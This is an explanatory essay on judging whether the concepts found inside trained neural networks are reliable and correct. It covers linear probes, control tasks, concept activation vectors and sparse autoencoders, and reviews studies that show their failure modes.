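# How to judge whether the internal concepts of a trained neural network are reliable and correct

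## What does it mean for a network to have a concept, and to have it right?

A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. Its designers specify how it learns but not what it learns. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside trained networks, and researchers in the field often describe their findings in terms of concepts. They report that an image classifier has a concept of a horse, or a language model a concept of a lie, because some pattern in the network's internal activity appears when horses or lies do. Engineers and regulators may want to rely on such reports, for instance to work out why a car braked. Whether they can depends on which of several things the researchers mean by "the network has the concept."

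### Activations, layers and directions

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from earlier layers. Training repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the right answers and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error, without anyone choosing what a particular neuron will do.

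For each input, every layer of a network produces a list of numbers called its activation. A layer of 1,000 neurons produces 1,000 numbers, which can be treated as a vector, or a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions. The most common view is that each concept corresponds to a direction in this space. If h(x) is the activation for an input x, and φ is a vector of length one, then the product φ·h(x) measures how far the activation extends along φ. If φ is the direction for "pedestrian", the product should be large for images with pedestrians and small for other images, and adding some of φ to the activation should shift the network's output towards what it produces when a pedestrian is present.

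*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls this the linear representation hypothesis. The strong version applies to all concepts, so that any activation is roughly a weighted sum of concept directions, h(x) ≈ Σ αᵢφᵢ, while the weak version applies only to some. The survey finds good support for the weak version but enough counterexamples to the strong one that it treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation. It also warns against reading too much into a successful result. For example, researchers have found a direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing requests, but the model may represent refusal in other ways too.

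Early researchers looked for concepts in single neurons, which would be more convenient than directions. But many neurons turned out to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several concepts with no obvious connection. One neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network encodes many more features (directions or units that stand for concepts) than it has neurons, so each neuron helps encode many features. This is possible because a space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles.

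That explanation is now in dispute. In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that the field had misread its classic examples, one of which Cammarata had helped to find, and estimated that about 90 percent of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron) in one language model have one main job. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found one role, or one dominant role, in most neurons of a related model. It also found some genuinely polysemantic neurons, but notes that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends on what one counts as a single concept. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases sampled. Even when individual neurons are easy to interpret,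 a model's computation can still be complex. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counted the neurons that a model must keep, for each piece of text it processes, to leave its predictions almost unchanged. In one family of models the count rose from about 14,000 in the smallest to about 286,000 in the largest. The dispute affects where to look for a concept, but a researcher still has to work out what a candidate stands for, whether it is a neuron or a direction.

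### Four claims in one sentence

An imaginary driving network takes in camera images and controls the steering and brakes. Its engineers report that one of its middle layers has the concepts "pedestrian", "head" and "red light".

People who say a network has the concept "pedestrian" may mean only that the concept is decodable, so that a probe, a small classifier trained on a layer's activations, can predict whether the image shows a pedestrian. They may mean that the concept applies to the right things, so that some internal state is on for every pedestrian, including a child in a dinosaur costume or a man lying in the road, and off for everything else, including a cardboard figure outside a shop. They may mean that the concept stands in the right relations to other concepts. For example, every pedestrian is a person, and a head showing above a parked car usually belongs to a pedestrian.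 Or they may mean that the network uses the concept, so that braking depends on it.

None of these guarantees the others. If the engineers trained and tested their probe on city footage in which nearly everyone walks upright, the probe could score 99 percent by detecting "upright figure" and still miss the man on the asphalt. "Pedestrian" would then be decodable on that footage, but the state that the probe reads would not apply to the right things. Even if the internal state matched pedestrians perfectly, including those in costumes, the state for "person" might stay off for the child dressed as a dinosaur. The network's states would then jointly describe a pedestrian who is not a person. Conversely, a network that classes shop mannequins as pedestrians, as persons and as having heads keeps all these relations intact but is wrong about the mannequins.

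Whether a network uses a concept is also a separate question from whether the concept is correct or whether a probe can find it. The brakes might respond to a cruder signal, such as "something large is close and moving", while no later layer uses the network's excellent representation of pedestrians. Deleting that representation would not change the braking. Or the brakes might depend entirely on a state that the engineers have labelled "red light" but that responds to any red glow, including the tail lights of the next car. The network may even use a concept that the probe cannot find, since most probes detect only linear patterns and the network may encode the concept in some other form.

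Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, combines two of these demands in a definition. Part of a model represents a concept if it is active when instances of the concept appear, and if removing or manipulating it changes the role that the concept plays in the prediction. Freiesleben then applies this definition to some well-known evidence. Bau and colleagues had compared the image regions that most strongly activate a unit with the regions that human annotators had labeled with a concept such as "airplane". They scored the match by dividing the area the two regions share by the total area they cover. A score of 0.04 was enough for a unit to count as a detector, and the best examples reached only about 0.3. In one network, 37 units counted as airplane detectors. In a follow-up study, removing units lowered performance on individual classes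 by about 8 percent on average, and by 50 percent in one extreme case.

Freiesleben concludes that the units match their concepts poorly and that the network relies little on them. The first claim is hard to dispute, but the second is less certain. If 37 units carry overlapping information, removing a few would do little harm even in a network that relied on the whole group. Freiesleben expects that removing all 37 would barely matter either, but that is an untested guess.

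### Concepts as things and as inferences

Freiesleben's definition leaves out relations between concepts. They are central for Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, who otherwise asks for very little: no consciousness and no mental states, only certain abilities. Räz relies on a distinction that goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege. The extension of a concept is the collection of things that fall under it. Its meaning, or intension, is the knowledge that people draw on when they decide whether something falls under it. A network shows that it has the extension when its activation patterns sort instances from non-instances. To have some of the meaning as well, it must represent some of the inferences that the concept supports. A cat is an animal; it has four legs, a head and, usually, fur. (That "usually" does not apply to being an animal, and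 theories of concepts disagree about which kind of link matters more.)

Räz thinks that networks do meet this modest standard. The evidence comes from emergent concepts, which nobody labelled during training. Bau and colleagues found that a network trained to classify scenes had units that respond to airplanes and contribute to recognising both airfields and hangars. Räz argues that if one learned concept serves several classes, the network has learned relations between concepts as well as lists of instances. But this is evidence of only a limited relation, in which an airplane in the picture raises the score for "hangar". It doesn't show what happens with an empty hangar, or whether the network's states are consistent with a rule such as "every airplane is a vehicle".

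Räz worries more about how researchers know which concept they have found. All the methods he reviews identify a concept through examples, either images that a researcher collects or image regions that a researcher or program must recognise. These examples are only some of the things the concept applies to, and many other concepts apply to them too. Where a person sees an airplane, the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. This is a version of what the philosopher W. V. O. Quine called the indeterminacy of reference. An automatic method with a fixed list of concepts also returns the best match on the list even when the correct concept is not there. The engineers of the driving network could have the same trouble identifying "red light". If all their example images of red lights also show stationary traffic, they may have found the direction for stationary traffic,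 and adding more images of the same kind would not reveal the mistake.

One remedy that Räz suggests is synthetic data, in which the makers know and label the intermediate concepts as well as the final classes.

### A specification that networks can fail

Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, had already run an experiment with data of that sort. They turned parts of the philosopher Jerry Fodor's 1998 account of what concepts have to be into unit tests, the small pass-or-fail checks that programmers write for software. Their images show arrangements of simple figures, with three possible layouts, three shapes and two kinds of outline, which combine into 18 classes with invented names. A "dax", for instance, consists of ovals with clean outlines in a horizontal layout. They tested five image networks, three already trained on large image collections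 and two that started from random weights.

The test of grounding is whether the names a system gives follow the properties that define them. Lovering and Pavlick generated images that matched in everything except one such property, and the systems named about 98 percent correctly. They then added a spurious correlation, a cue that predicts the answer without being part of it, by giving 99 percent of the training images in a class the same colour. On new images that broke this link, the pretrained networks still scored about 75 percent, compared with 5.6 percent for guessing.

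Next they asked whether the network represents "vertical" the same way regardless of the other properties it appears with. They trained probes to recognise each property in a single context, for example layout in clean-edged ovals only, and tested them on combinations that were not in the training data. Accuracy was again around 75 percent, and it rose when the probes were trained on more varied combinations.

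In a third test, for modularity, Lovering and Pavlick erased one property from the activations by finding the direction that best separates its values and removing the variation along it. The accuracy of the probe for that property mostly dropped to about chance, while the accuracy of the probes for the other properties mostly stayed above the pass mark of 75 percent. They admit that this pass mark is arbitrary.

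All five networks failed the causality test. Erasing layout should leave the image-naming classifier unable to tell a "dax" from a "slup", which differs from it only in layout, but the classifier's accuracy on layout stayed far above chance. When the researchers erased more directions, performance fell on every property at once, which is also a failure because erasing layout should affect only layout. So probes could read each property from one part of the activations, but the classifier was getting its answers from somewhere else.

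The reason is less clear. The network may represent "dax" as a unit alongside its parts, with the classifier using only the whole. Or the eraser may have been too weak. It removes only linear information, and the main results come from removing only the single most prominent direction, so information about the layout may have remained. Lovering and Pavlick say they cannot tell whether the flaw is in the representation or in the tool. A follow-up across layers did not settle the question. Parts became decodable before wholes, as one would expect if the network builds wholes from parts, but in most of the networks the probes for the parts and the classifier for the wholes erred on different images until the final layer. The naming classifier was also a linear one that the researchers had trained on top of each network's output. The failure therefore concerns what that classifier uses, and it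 is only weak evidence of how the pretrained networks use shape or layout in their original tasks.

Of the four claims about the driving network, these tests cover decodability, application to the right things, and use. They cover relations only narrowly, by checking that one part of a combined concept can be removed without damaging the others. A network could pass all four tests and still break the rule that every pedestrian is a person.

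### Reliable and wrong

A finding about a concept is reliable if it stays the same with new data, under new conditions and with a new random seed (the arbitrary starting point of a training run or a search). It is correct if the concept found is the one the researchers meant. Twenty probes trained on different samples of the city footage may find almost the same direction, yet all track "upright figure" instead of "pedestrian" because no sample includes people lying down. Their agreement shows only that the footage contains a stable pattern.

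Unreliable findings are easier to catch. Activation maximisation searches for the artificial image that most strongly activates a given unit. Freiesleben shows three such images for one unit, produced by runs with slightly different starting points and objectives. People can make out cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies in them. The unit may be polysemantic or the method may be unstable, and we cannot tell which from the pictures alone. A convincing picture is weak evidence in any case. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that several interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights.

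Räz calls the existing methods unreliable, but the complaint about shiny tubes concerns correctness, since a method could consistently return "airplane" and always be wrong. For the same reason, robustness analysis, another remedy Räz offers, helps less than one would hope. The idea, which comes from population biology, is that a result deserves more trust if methods with different weaknesses agree on it, because "truth is at the intersection of independent lies". Räz would combine activation maximisation with concept activation vectors, the directions that linear probes learn from example images. These methods fail in different ways, but a person chooses the example images for the vectors and names the pictures that activation maximisation produces, so someone who expects airplanes may get airplanes from both.

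Judging correctness also requires a standard, which someone has to choose. In Lovering and Pavlick's experiment, the standard was the program that drew the images. The researchers asked 150 people to sort new images after seeing three examples of each class, and the majority answer was right by this standard only 63 percent of the time, partly because clean and fuzzy outlines were hard to tell apart. If human answers had been the standard, the networks would have been counted wrong for detecting a real difference.

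Outside such experiments, no program provides the correct answers, and a network's categories need not match human ones. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts, and they explicitly allow for concepts that people have no words for. Freiesleben, drawing on work by Ilyas and colleagues, gives the example of a texture typical of sweaters, which predicts them well even in new photographs but which people don't use to recognise them. Reliance on such cues may explain why noise too faint for people to notice can make a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. Räz adds that categories depend on one another. A language with more colour words divides the whole range of colours differently, and by analogy a network that must also recognise cyclists may draw the boundary of "pedestrian" in a different place.

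The boundary a network's concept should be judged against depends on how the engineers describe the concept. If they write "pedestrian" in a safety document, readers will take the word in its ordinary sense, so the human concept is the standard. Someone still has to make it precise, for example by deciding whether a person pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian. The network might brake for "anything that could step into the road", which includes deer and excludes people behind a fence. That category could well be better for driving, but reporting it as "pedestrian" would still be a mistake, because readers would expect it to include the people behind the fence. If no human word fits the network's category, researchers can measure how stable it is and how much it contributes to the driving, but they cannot call it correct or incorrect until someone has said what it is supposed to pick out.

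## What does an accurate probe show?

Claims that a network has a concept often rest on a probe. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the method for studying a network's layers, and found that a linear classifier separates the classes better at each successive layer. Researchers have since trained probes for concepts ranging from parts of speech to whether a statement is false. But a probe can score highly without detecting the concept at all.

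### From labelled images to a direction

Suppose the engineers of the driving network want a probe for "pedestrian". They collect images and label each one 1 if it shows a pedestrian and 0 if it doesn't. They run every image through the network, whose weights stay fixed, and record the activation h(x) at one chosen layer. Then they set some of the images aside and train a classifier on the activations of the rest. The usual choice is logistic regression, which calculates

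p(x) = σ(w·h(x) + b).

Here w contains one weight for each number in the activation, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts w and b to minimise the average of −[y log p(x) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(x))], where y is the label. This penalty is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The engineers then apply the probe to the images they set aside and treat any probability above 0.5 as a "yes". The held-out accuracy is the fraction of these images that the probe gets right.

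If a layer had only two neurons and training gave w = (3, 4) and b = −5, an image with the activation h = (1, 1) would get w·h + b = 2 and a "yes" probability of 0.88. The points where w·h + b = 0 form the boundary between "yes" and "no", which is a line in this example and a flat surface in larger layers. The vector w is at right angles to this boundary and points in the direction that raises the probability of "yes" fastest. Dividing w by its length gives the concept activation vector (CAV), v = w/‖w‖, which is (0.6, 0.8) here.

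Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced CAVs in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* so that people could test a network for concepts they chose, such as "striped", using sets as small as 30 pictures. Because even a random set of pictures yields a CAV, they retrained each CAV, typically 500 times, against different random pictures and kept it only if its estimated effect on the network's output was consistent. This check removes meaningless CAVs, but not stable ones that represent the wrong concept, such as "upright figure".

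Held-out images are essential because a layer often has far more dimensions than there are training images, so a flat boundary can nearly always separate the two groups of training images, whatever their labels. Even a held-out score needs a baseline for comparison. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, asks whether 87.8 percent is high or low. If 90 percent of the test images show no pedestrian, a probe that always answers "no" would score higher.

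### When the probe learns the task itself

A probe is a small learning program, so it can learn things that the network never learned. An engineer could train a powerful classifier to find pedestrians in raw camera pixels, but its success would not show that the pixels contain the concept of a pedestrian. Activations preserve much of the input, so a probe could also learn to find pedestrians from them even if the network has no such concept. The risk is greater with multilayer perceptron (MLP) probes, which are small neural networks and can combine the numbers in an activation in much more complicated ways than linear probes can.

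The two classic remedies date from 2019 and 2020. Their inventors developed them on ELMo, a language model that is now of historical interest only, and on the task of labelling each word in a text with its part of speech. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, and used that tag wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might always count as an adverb. ELMo's training could not have prepared its activations for such tags, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They called the gap between the two scores selectivity:

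selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels.

Suppose probe A gets 97 percent of the real tags right and 93 percent of the random ones, while probe B gets 95 and 70 percent. A's selectivity is 4 points and B's is 25. Probe A can learn almost any table of words and tags from these activations, so it might have scored 97 percent even if the activations did little more than identify each word. Probe B is much worse at memorising arbitrary tags but still gets nearly all the real ones right, most likely because the activations already group nouns with nouns and verbs with verbs, which gives B a simple pattern to find. B's result is therefore better evidence that the network organises words by part of speech, though A's also supports this weakly.

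Hewitt and Liang's actual figures were close to these. An MLP predicted 97.3 percent of the real tags correctly and 92.8 percent of the random ones, while a linear probe predicted 97.2 and 71.2 percent. Cutting the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its score on the random tags to 80.6 percent but hardly changed its score on the real ones. The selectivity results also cast doubt on the common conclusion that ELMo's first layer represents the tags better than its second. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2 against 96.6 percent) but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). The first layer may have scored higher only because words are easier to identify there.

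*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike natural language, because "love" can be a noun or a verb but always has the same tag in a control task. Belinkov adds that control tasks suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to build them for whole sentences. Images raise the same difficulty. If the engineers gave every image its own random label, no probe could predict the labels of new images, so the control score would always be about 50 percent. They would have to attach the random labels to something that recurs, such as the street where the car was driving. A probe that learned those labels would have to recognise streets, and might then predict pedestrians by remembering which streets are busy.

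Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how much effort it takes to reach a given accuracy. Imagine two people who both have the activations, only one of whom has the labels. How many bits must she send so that the other can reconstruct every label? If a probe gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label costs −log₂ p bits. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, and a probability of 1/8 costs 3 bits. But the receiver needs the probe as well. In the version that is easier to apply, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block, of t₁ labels, goes without a probe and costs log₂ K bits per label if there are K possible labels. Both people then train the same probe on that block, use it to encode the next one, retrain it on everything sent so far, and continue to the end. The total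 is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1),

where pᵢ is the probability that a probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels of the next. If the labels follow a simple pattern in the activations, the probe picks it up early and the later blocks are cheap. The other version charges for the probe's weights directly:

L = KL(β‖α) − E[Σ log₂ p(y | h)].

Here α is a distribution over weights that the two people agree on beforehand, β is the distribution after training, KL measures how far β has moved from α, and E is the average over weights drawn from β.

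Both versions clearly separated the real tags from the random ones. On ELMo's first layer, an MLP correctly predicted 97.5 percent of the real tags and 91.9 percent of the random ones, but the block method needed 96 kilobits to encode the real tags and 515 to encode the random ones. On the layer below, which represents each word without its context, the MLP was more accurate on the random tags (96.3 percent against 93.7), but the random tags still needed a longer code (302 kilobits against 173).

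Researchers still need such checks. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained MLP probes on internal vectors that steer language models towards simple tasks. For one task, naming the colour of an object, the probes had the right answer among their top ten guesses at least 82 percent of the time in all six models, but the control probes did as well or better. The task had only about eight colours, so a probe could do well just by learning which ones they were.

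### When the probe learns a correlated cue

Testing a probe on random labels cannot rule out that it relies on a correlated cue. A linear "pedestrian" probe that had actually found "upright figure" would still do badly on random labels, because those are unrelated to upright figures too. It would therefore have high selectivity and a short description length. High selectivity shows only that the activations encode something correlated with the labels, so Barez and colleagues go too far when they treat it as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the target property.

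In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) measured how accurate a probe can be using cues alone. They used ResNet50, a standard image classifier, and 148 kinds of object, including horses, cars and buildings. For each kind, they trained a linear probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without, and tested it on 100 of each.

They then trained a second probe without any images of the object. For "horse", they ran the first probe on further images without horses and collected 50 that it wrongly classified as containing one, perhaps pictures of pastures or fences. They labelled these false positives "horse" and trained the second probe to separate them from ordinary images without horses. They tested it on the same held-out images as the first probe, half of which showed horses.

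Averaged over the 148 concepts, the normal probes were right 81 percent of the time and the deliberately misaligned ones 74 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent. The two directions were also similar, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.62, on a scale where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. By comparison, the normal CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", which tend to appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

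So a probe can come close to normal accuracy without being trained on any examples of its concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also conclude that much of the normal probes' accuracy comes from spurious correlations. That is plausible, but the similarity of 0.62 is weaker evidence for it than it looks, because they used the first probe to select the training images for the second. Images that score high along one direction will tend to produce a similar direction, whatever the first direction represents. Some false positives may also share real features of the concept. Cows share many visual features with horses, so a probe trained on cows would find some horses without relying on the grass.

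For more direct evidence, they also generated images that strongly activate the CAV for "car" and saw vegetation and stretches of road in them. The vegetation and road became much fainter when they subtracted the part that the CAV shared with its misaligned counterpart.

One proposal is to replace plain accuracy with three kinds of measurement. One of these, hard accuracy, is accuracy on images that place the object in front of a random new background. In a repeated comparison, normal probes fell from 83 percent on ordinary images to 55 percent on these, barely better than guessing. Probes trained to match the outlines of objects scored only 63 percent on ordinary images but lost only 4 points on the new backgrounds. Some of the normal probes' drop may come from the network itself, which might not process a cut-out horse in a kitchen very well.

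The segmentation score is the share of the positive contributions to w·h(x) that comes from inside the object's outline. Researchers can calculate how much each region contributes because activations in this layer keep a rough map of the image. The score was 0.16 for normal probes and 0.23 for those trained on outlines. What counts as a low score depends on the size of the object, since a probe that drew evenly on the whole image would score 0.1 for an object filling a tenth of it.

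Augmentation robustness tests a probe on images altered in ways that leave the object in place, such as flipping them, removing the colour, adding noise or replacing the background. If Δh is the change in the activation, the score is the average of 1 − |v·Δh|/‖Δh‖, which is 1 when none of the change lies along the CAV. Every type of probe scored above 0.9, but a random vector would also score close to 1, because almost any two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles. Hard accuracy is the most informative of these measures, although it covers only cues in the background.

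Probes can rely on misleading cues in diagrams as well as in photographs. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) describes probes that were supposed to report the colour of node A in a diagram. On some image patches, they reached 100 percent accuracy by reading the colour of whatever node was there, without identifying it as A. To block this shortcut, the researchers added diagrams with no node A and trained the probes to answer "not applicable" for them.

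In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan, 2026), linear probes for moral judgements were up to 95 percent accurate. The researchers decided against random-label controls, partly because the probes transferred well between some ethical frameworks and badly between others. They thought memorised surface cues could not explain this pattern. But when they later reworded the test scenarios without changing their meaning, the probes' new predictions correlated only weakly with the old ones, which showed that the probes had partly learned the benchmark's phrasing.

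Better data can prevent some of these failures. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) keeps whole types of scenario out of the training data and compares its probes with a classifier that uses only the surface text. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026), Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues used a driving simulator to make sets of images that are identical except for one thing, such as the presence of a pedestrian. A probe then can't use the background to tell the images apart. But it might still be detecting any added object rather than pedestrians specifically, so engineers would also need matching scenes with a dustbin or a cardboard figure in the same spot.

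### What low accuracy leaves open

A low score is even harder to interpret than a high one. Theodoridis and colleagues tested six small vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They found a clear linear signal for whether an object was present, but no single direction in the activations that encoded which way the object was facing. They stress that by "not encoded" they mean "not linearly encoded". At short distances, some information about orientation was still available from the spatial layout of the activations.

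When a probe fails, the network may lack the concept. It may also encode the concept non-linearly or in another layer, or the engineers may have had too few examples or poor labels. If the same probe design succeeds on another concept, as it did with presence in these models, faulty technique is a less likely explanation, but the network may still encode the first concept non-linearly.

A more flexible probe can look for non-linear encoding. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) subtracts the accuracy of a linear read-out from that of an MLP and treats a large gap as a sign of it. This brings back the problem of probes that learn the task themselves. When Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict which other word each word in a sentence depends on grammatically, an MLP scored 92.3 percent and a simpler probe 89.0 percent, but the MLP also scored 93.0 percent on the random version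 of the task. Its advantage could come from grammatical information that the simpler probe cannot reach, or just from its greater capacity to memorise.

### Sound and unsound uses

Barez and colleagues sort the uses of probes as follows.

| Sound | Unsound |
|---|---|
| Establishing that information about a property is present | Claiming that the network uses the property |
| Comparing how strongly different layers encode it | Concluding from low accuracy that the network does not encode it |
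| Auditing a network for sensitive information | Claiming to understand a mechanism from probes alone |
| Generating hypotheses for causal tests | Using probe results to support causal hypotheses |
| Early detection, or triage before further analysis | Judging alignment or safety from probe results |

A network may not use the information that a probe reads from its activations. Theodoridis and colleagues found cases in which a probe could read the correct answer to a question from the activations while the model answered wrongly. To find out whether a network uses the information, researchers have to change the activations, for example by removing a direction or patching in values from another input.

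Probes can be used to compare layers, but comparisons based on accuracy alone can mislead, as they did for ELMo. In ResNet50, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found several late layers where moving activations along the "dog" direction had no marked effect on dog-breed scores, even though probe accuracy generally rises with depth.

Correlated cues matter least in audits. If a probe can predict patients' ethnicity from a medical network's activations, later layers could use the same information, so it hardly matters whether the network encodes ethnicity itself or something like a postcode. Early detection can also tolerate a correlated cue if the cue still holds for the inputs the probe will be used on, which is hard to ensure for lie detectors.

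Barez and colleagues ask researchers who publish probe results to report control-task baselines, keep probes as simple as possible, test causal relevance, show trends across layers as well as the best score, distinguish information the network encodes from information it uses, and repeat the analysis with other seeds and data splits. A "pedestrian" probe that had learned "upright figure" could meet all of these standards if the network also brakes for upright figures. To detect the error, the engineers would need test images that separate pedestrians from upright figures, such as people lying in the road and mannequins standing on the pavement. They can make such images only for cues they have thought of.

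## Do features found without labels match real concepts?

A probe finds only concepts that someone has labeled. If the engineers of the driving network never label "wet road", they can't use a probe to discover that the network distinguishes wet roads from dry ones. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It breaks activations into thousands or millions of features, and people then try to work out what each feature stands for. They may give a feature the wrong name, or name one that stands for nothing in particular.

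### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on the activations of another network, whose weights stay fixed. Its encoder turns an activation h into a longer list of numbers, one for each feature:

zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·h + bᵢ).

The weights eᵢ and the constant bᵢ belong to feature i, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. A feature fires when its value zᵢ is above zero. For any one input most values are zero, which makes the list a sparse code. The decoder holds one direction dᵢ for each feature and rebuilds the activation by adding these directions up:

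ĥ = c + Σ zᵢdᵢ,

where c is a constant vector. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to minimise the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖.

Here ‖h − ĥ‖² is the reconstruction error, and the rest is a penalty for every feature that fires. The penalty includes the length of dᵢ because the SAE could otherwise shrink it without changing ĥ, by combining tiny values with very long directions. λ sets the trade-off between the two terms. If λ is zero, the SAE can use all its features at once, and if λ is very high, none will fire. Some newer designs use a fixed limit instead of a penalty. TopK SAEs keep only the k largest values for each input, and BatchTopK SAEs apply the limit to a whole batch of inputs. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate firing threshold for each feature, and Matryoshka SAEs learn nested sets of features.

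If activations are sums of a few concept directions, an SAE might find those directions, because it is trained to rebuild the activations from a few parts. But its loss rewards any set of directions that can rebuild the activations using only a few at a time, whether or not they match concepts.

### From a feature to a name

To name a feature, researchers usually search a large collection of texts or images for the inputs that give it its highest values. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model of the AI company Anthropic. For one feature, nearly all the top texts mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. At lower values, the feature was also active on texts about similar bridges, monuments and other tourist attractions, which a reader could not have guessed from the top texts alone.

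Templeton and colleagues suggest several reasons for this. The value may reflect how confident the network is, or how central an example is to the concept. The SAE may separate concepts imperfectly, or the name may be slightly off. They also argue that low values matter less because high ones have the most effect on the model's behaviour. But an engineer who takes any value above zero to mean "pedestrian" would still get a false alarm from every low one.

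Top examples also can't show the inputs on which a feature should have fired but didn't. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test images show pedestrians, and a feature fires on 50 images, 48 of which show pedestrians. Its precision, the share of its firings that are right, is 48/50, or 96 percent. Its recall, the share of pedestrian images it fires on, is 48/100, or 48 percent. A common way to combine the two is F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.64. The top examples would all show pedestrians, and the engineers would not see the 52 pedestrian images that the feature missed.

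Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured something close to recall without naming the features. They gave a language model 15 texts on which a feature fires, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many made the feature fire. Most features did well, but of 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Bad imitations don't explain these failures, because human raters found 79 percent of the texts that failed to make a feature fire indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 percent of the real examples themselves. The SAE's features as a whole may do worse, because the study had to exclude about four fifths of them, which either fired too rarely or did not fire reliably on shortened versions of their own examples.

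Rare features are the most likely to stop firing when a text is reworded. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, 2026) paraphrased texts and checked which features still fired in TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2, an early language model. Rare features still fired on 64.5 percent of the paraphrases when the SAE could use 32 features at a time, but on only 49.7 percent when it could use 128, although the rebuilding error fell. With a higher limit, more features are just above the cutoff, so a slight change of wording can drop them. Some of these losses are not errors, since a rare feature may stand for a particular wording that the paraphrase removed.

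### What the usual scores leave out

Researchers can't check millions of features by hand, so they rely on a few standard scores. The simplest is explained variance:

1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − E[h]‖².

The fraction of variance explained is 1 if the sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs every activation perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always returning the average activation. This score doesn't depend on whether any of the SAE's features represent meaningful concepts.

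Automated interpretability tests the names given to features. One language model reads a feature's top examples and writes a description, and a second model uses the description to predict which of 100 other texts make the feature fire. Typically 50 of them do and 50 are random texts that don't. The score is the share of correct predictions, and poor recall barely lowers it. In the same test on images, the feature that misses 52 of 100 pedestrians would score about 95 percent with the description "pedestrian". The description is right for 48 of every 50 images on which the feature fires, and for about 47 of 50 random images on which it doesn't, because few of those show pedestrians.

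Sparse probing starts from a labelled concept, such as positive sentiment. It picks the feature whose average value differs most between examples with and without the concept, then trains a probe on that feature alone. A probe that scores well may still rely on a cue that is merely correlated with the concept. The score also covers only the best feature for each tested concept, which leaves thousands of other features unevaluated.

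Causal editing means changing features and checking how the output changes. The usual test is RAVEL, in which a program learns which feature values to copy from "Tokyo" to "Paris" so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language of Paris. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. But a good score may depend on a very large group of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used this procedure for the countries of cities, and it selected between 2,828 and 12,900 of roughly 65,000 features, depending on the sparse autoencoder. They also removed single features in many contexts and found that few had a consistent effect on the output.

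### Partly random SAEs score almost as well

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether an SAE can get good scores without finding the right features. They first used artificial activations whose true features they knew. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each activation was the sum of about 20 of them. In the more realistic version, some features occurred in one activation in 16 and others in about one in 300,000. They then trained four SAE designs, each with 3,200 features and the right number firing at a time.

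The TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs each explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43 percent of the true features and the other three recovered 7 to 9 percent. Almost all the features they found were among the most common. In an easier version of the test, where every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of the features. BatchTopK found close matches for only 3 of the 3,200 but still explained about 67 percent of the variance.

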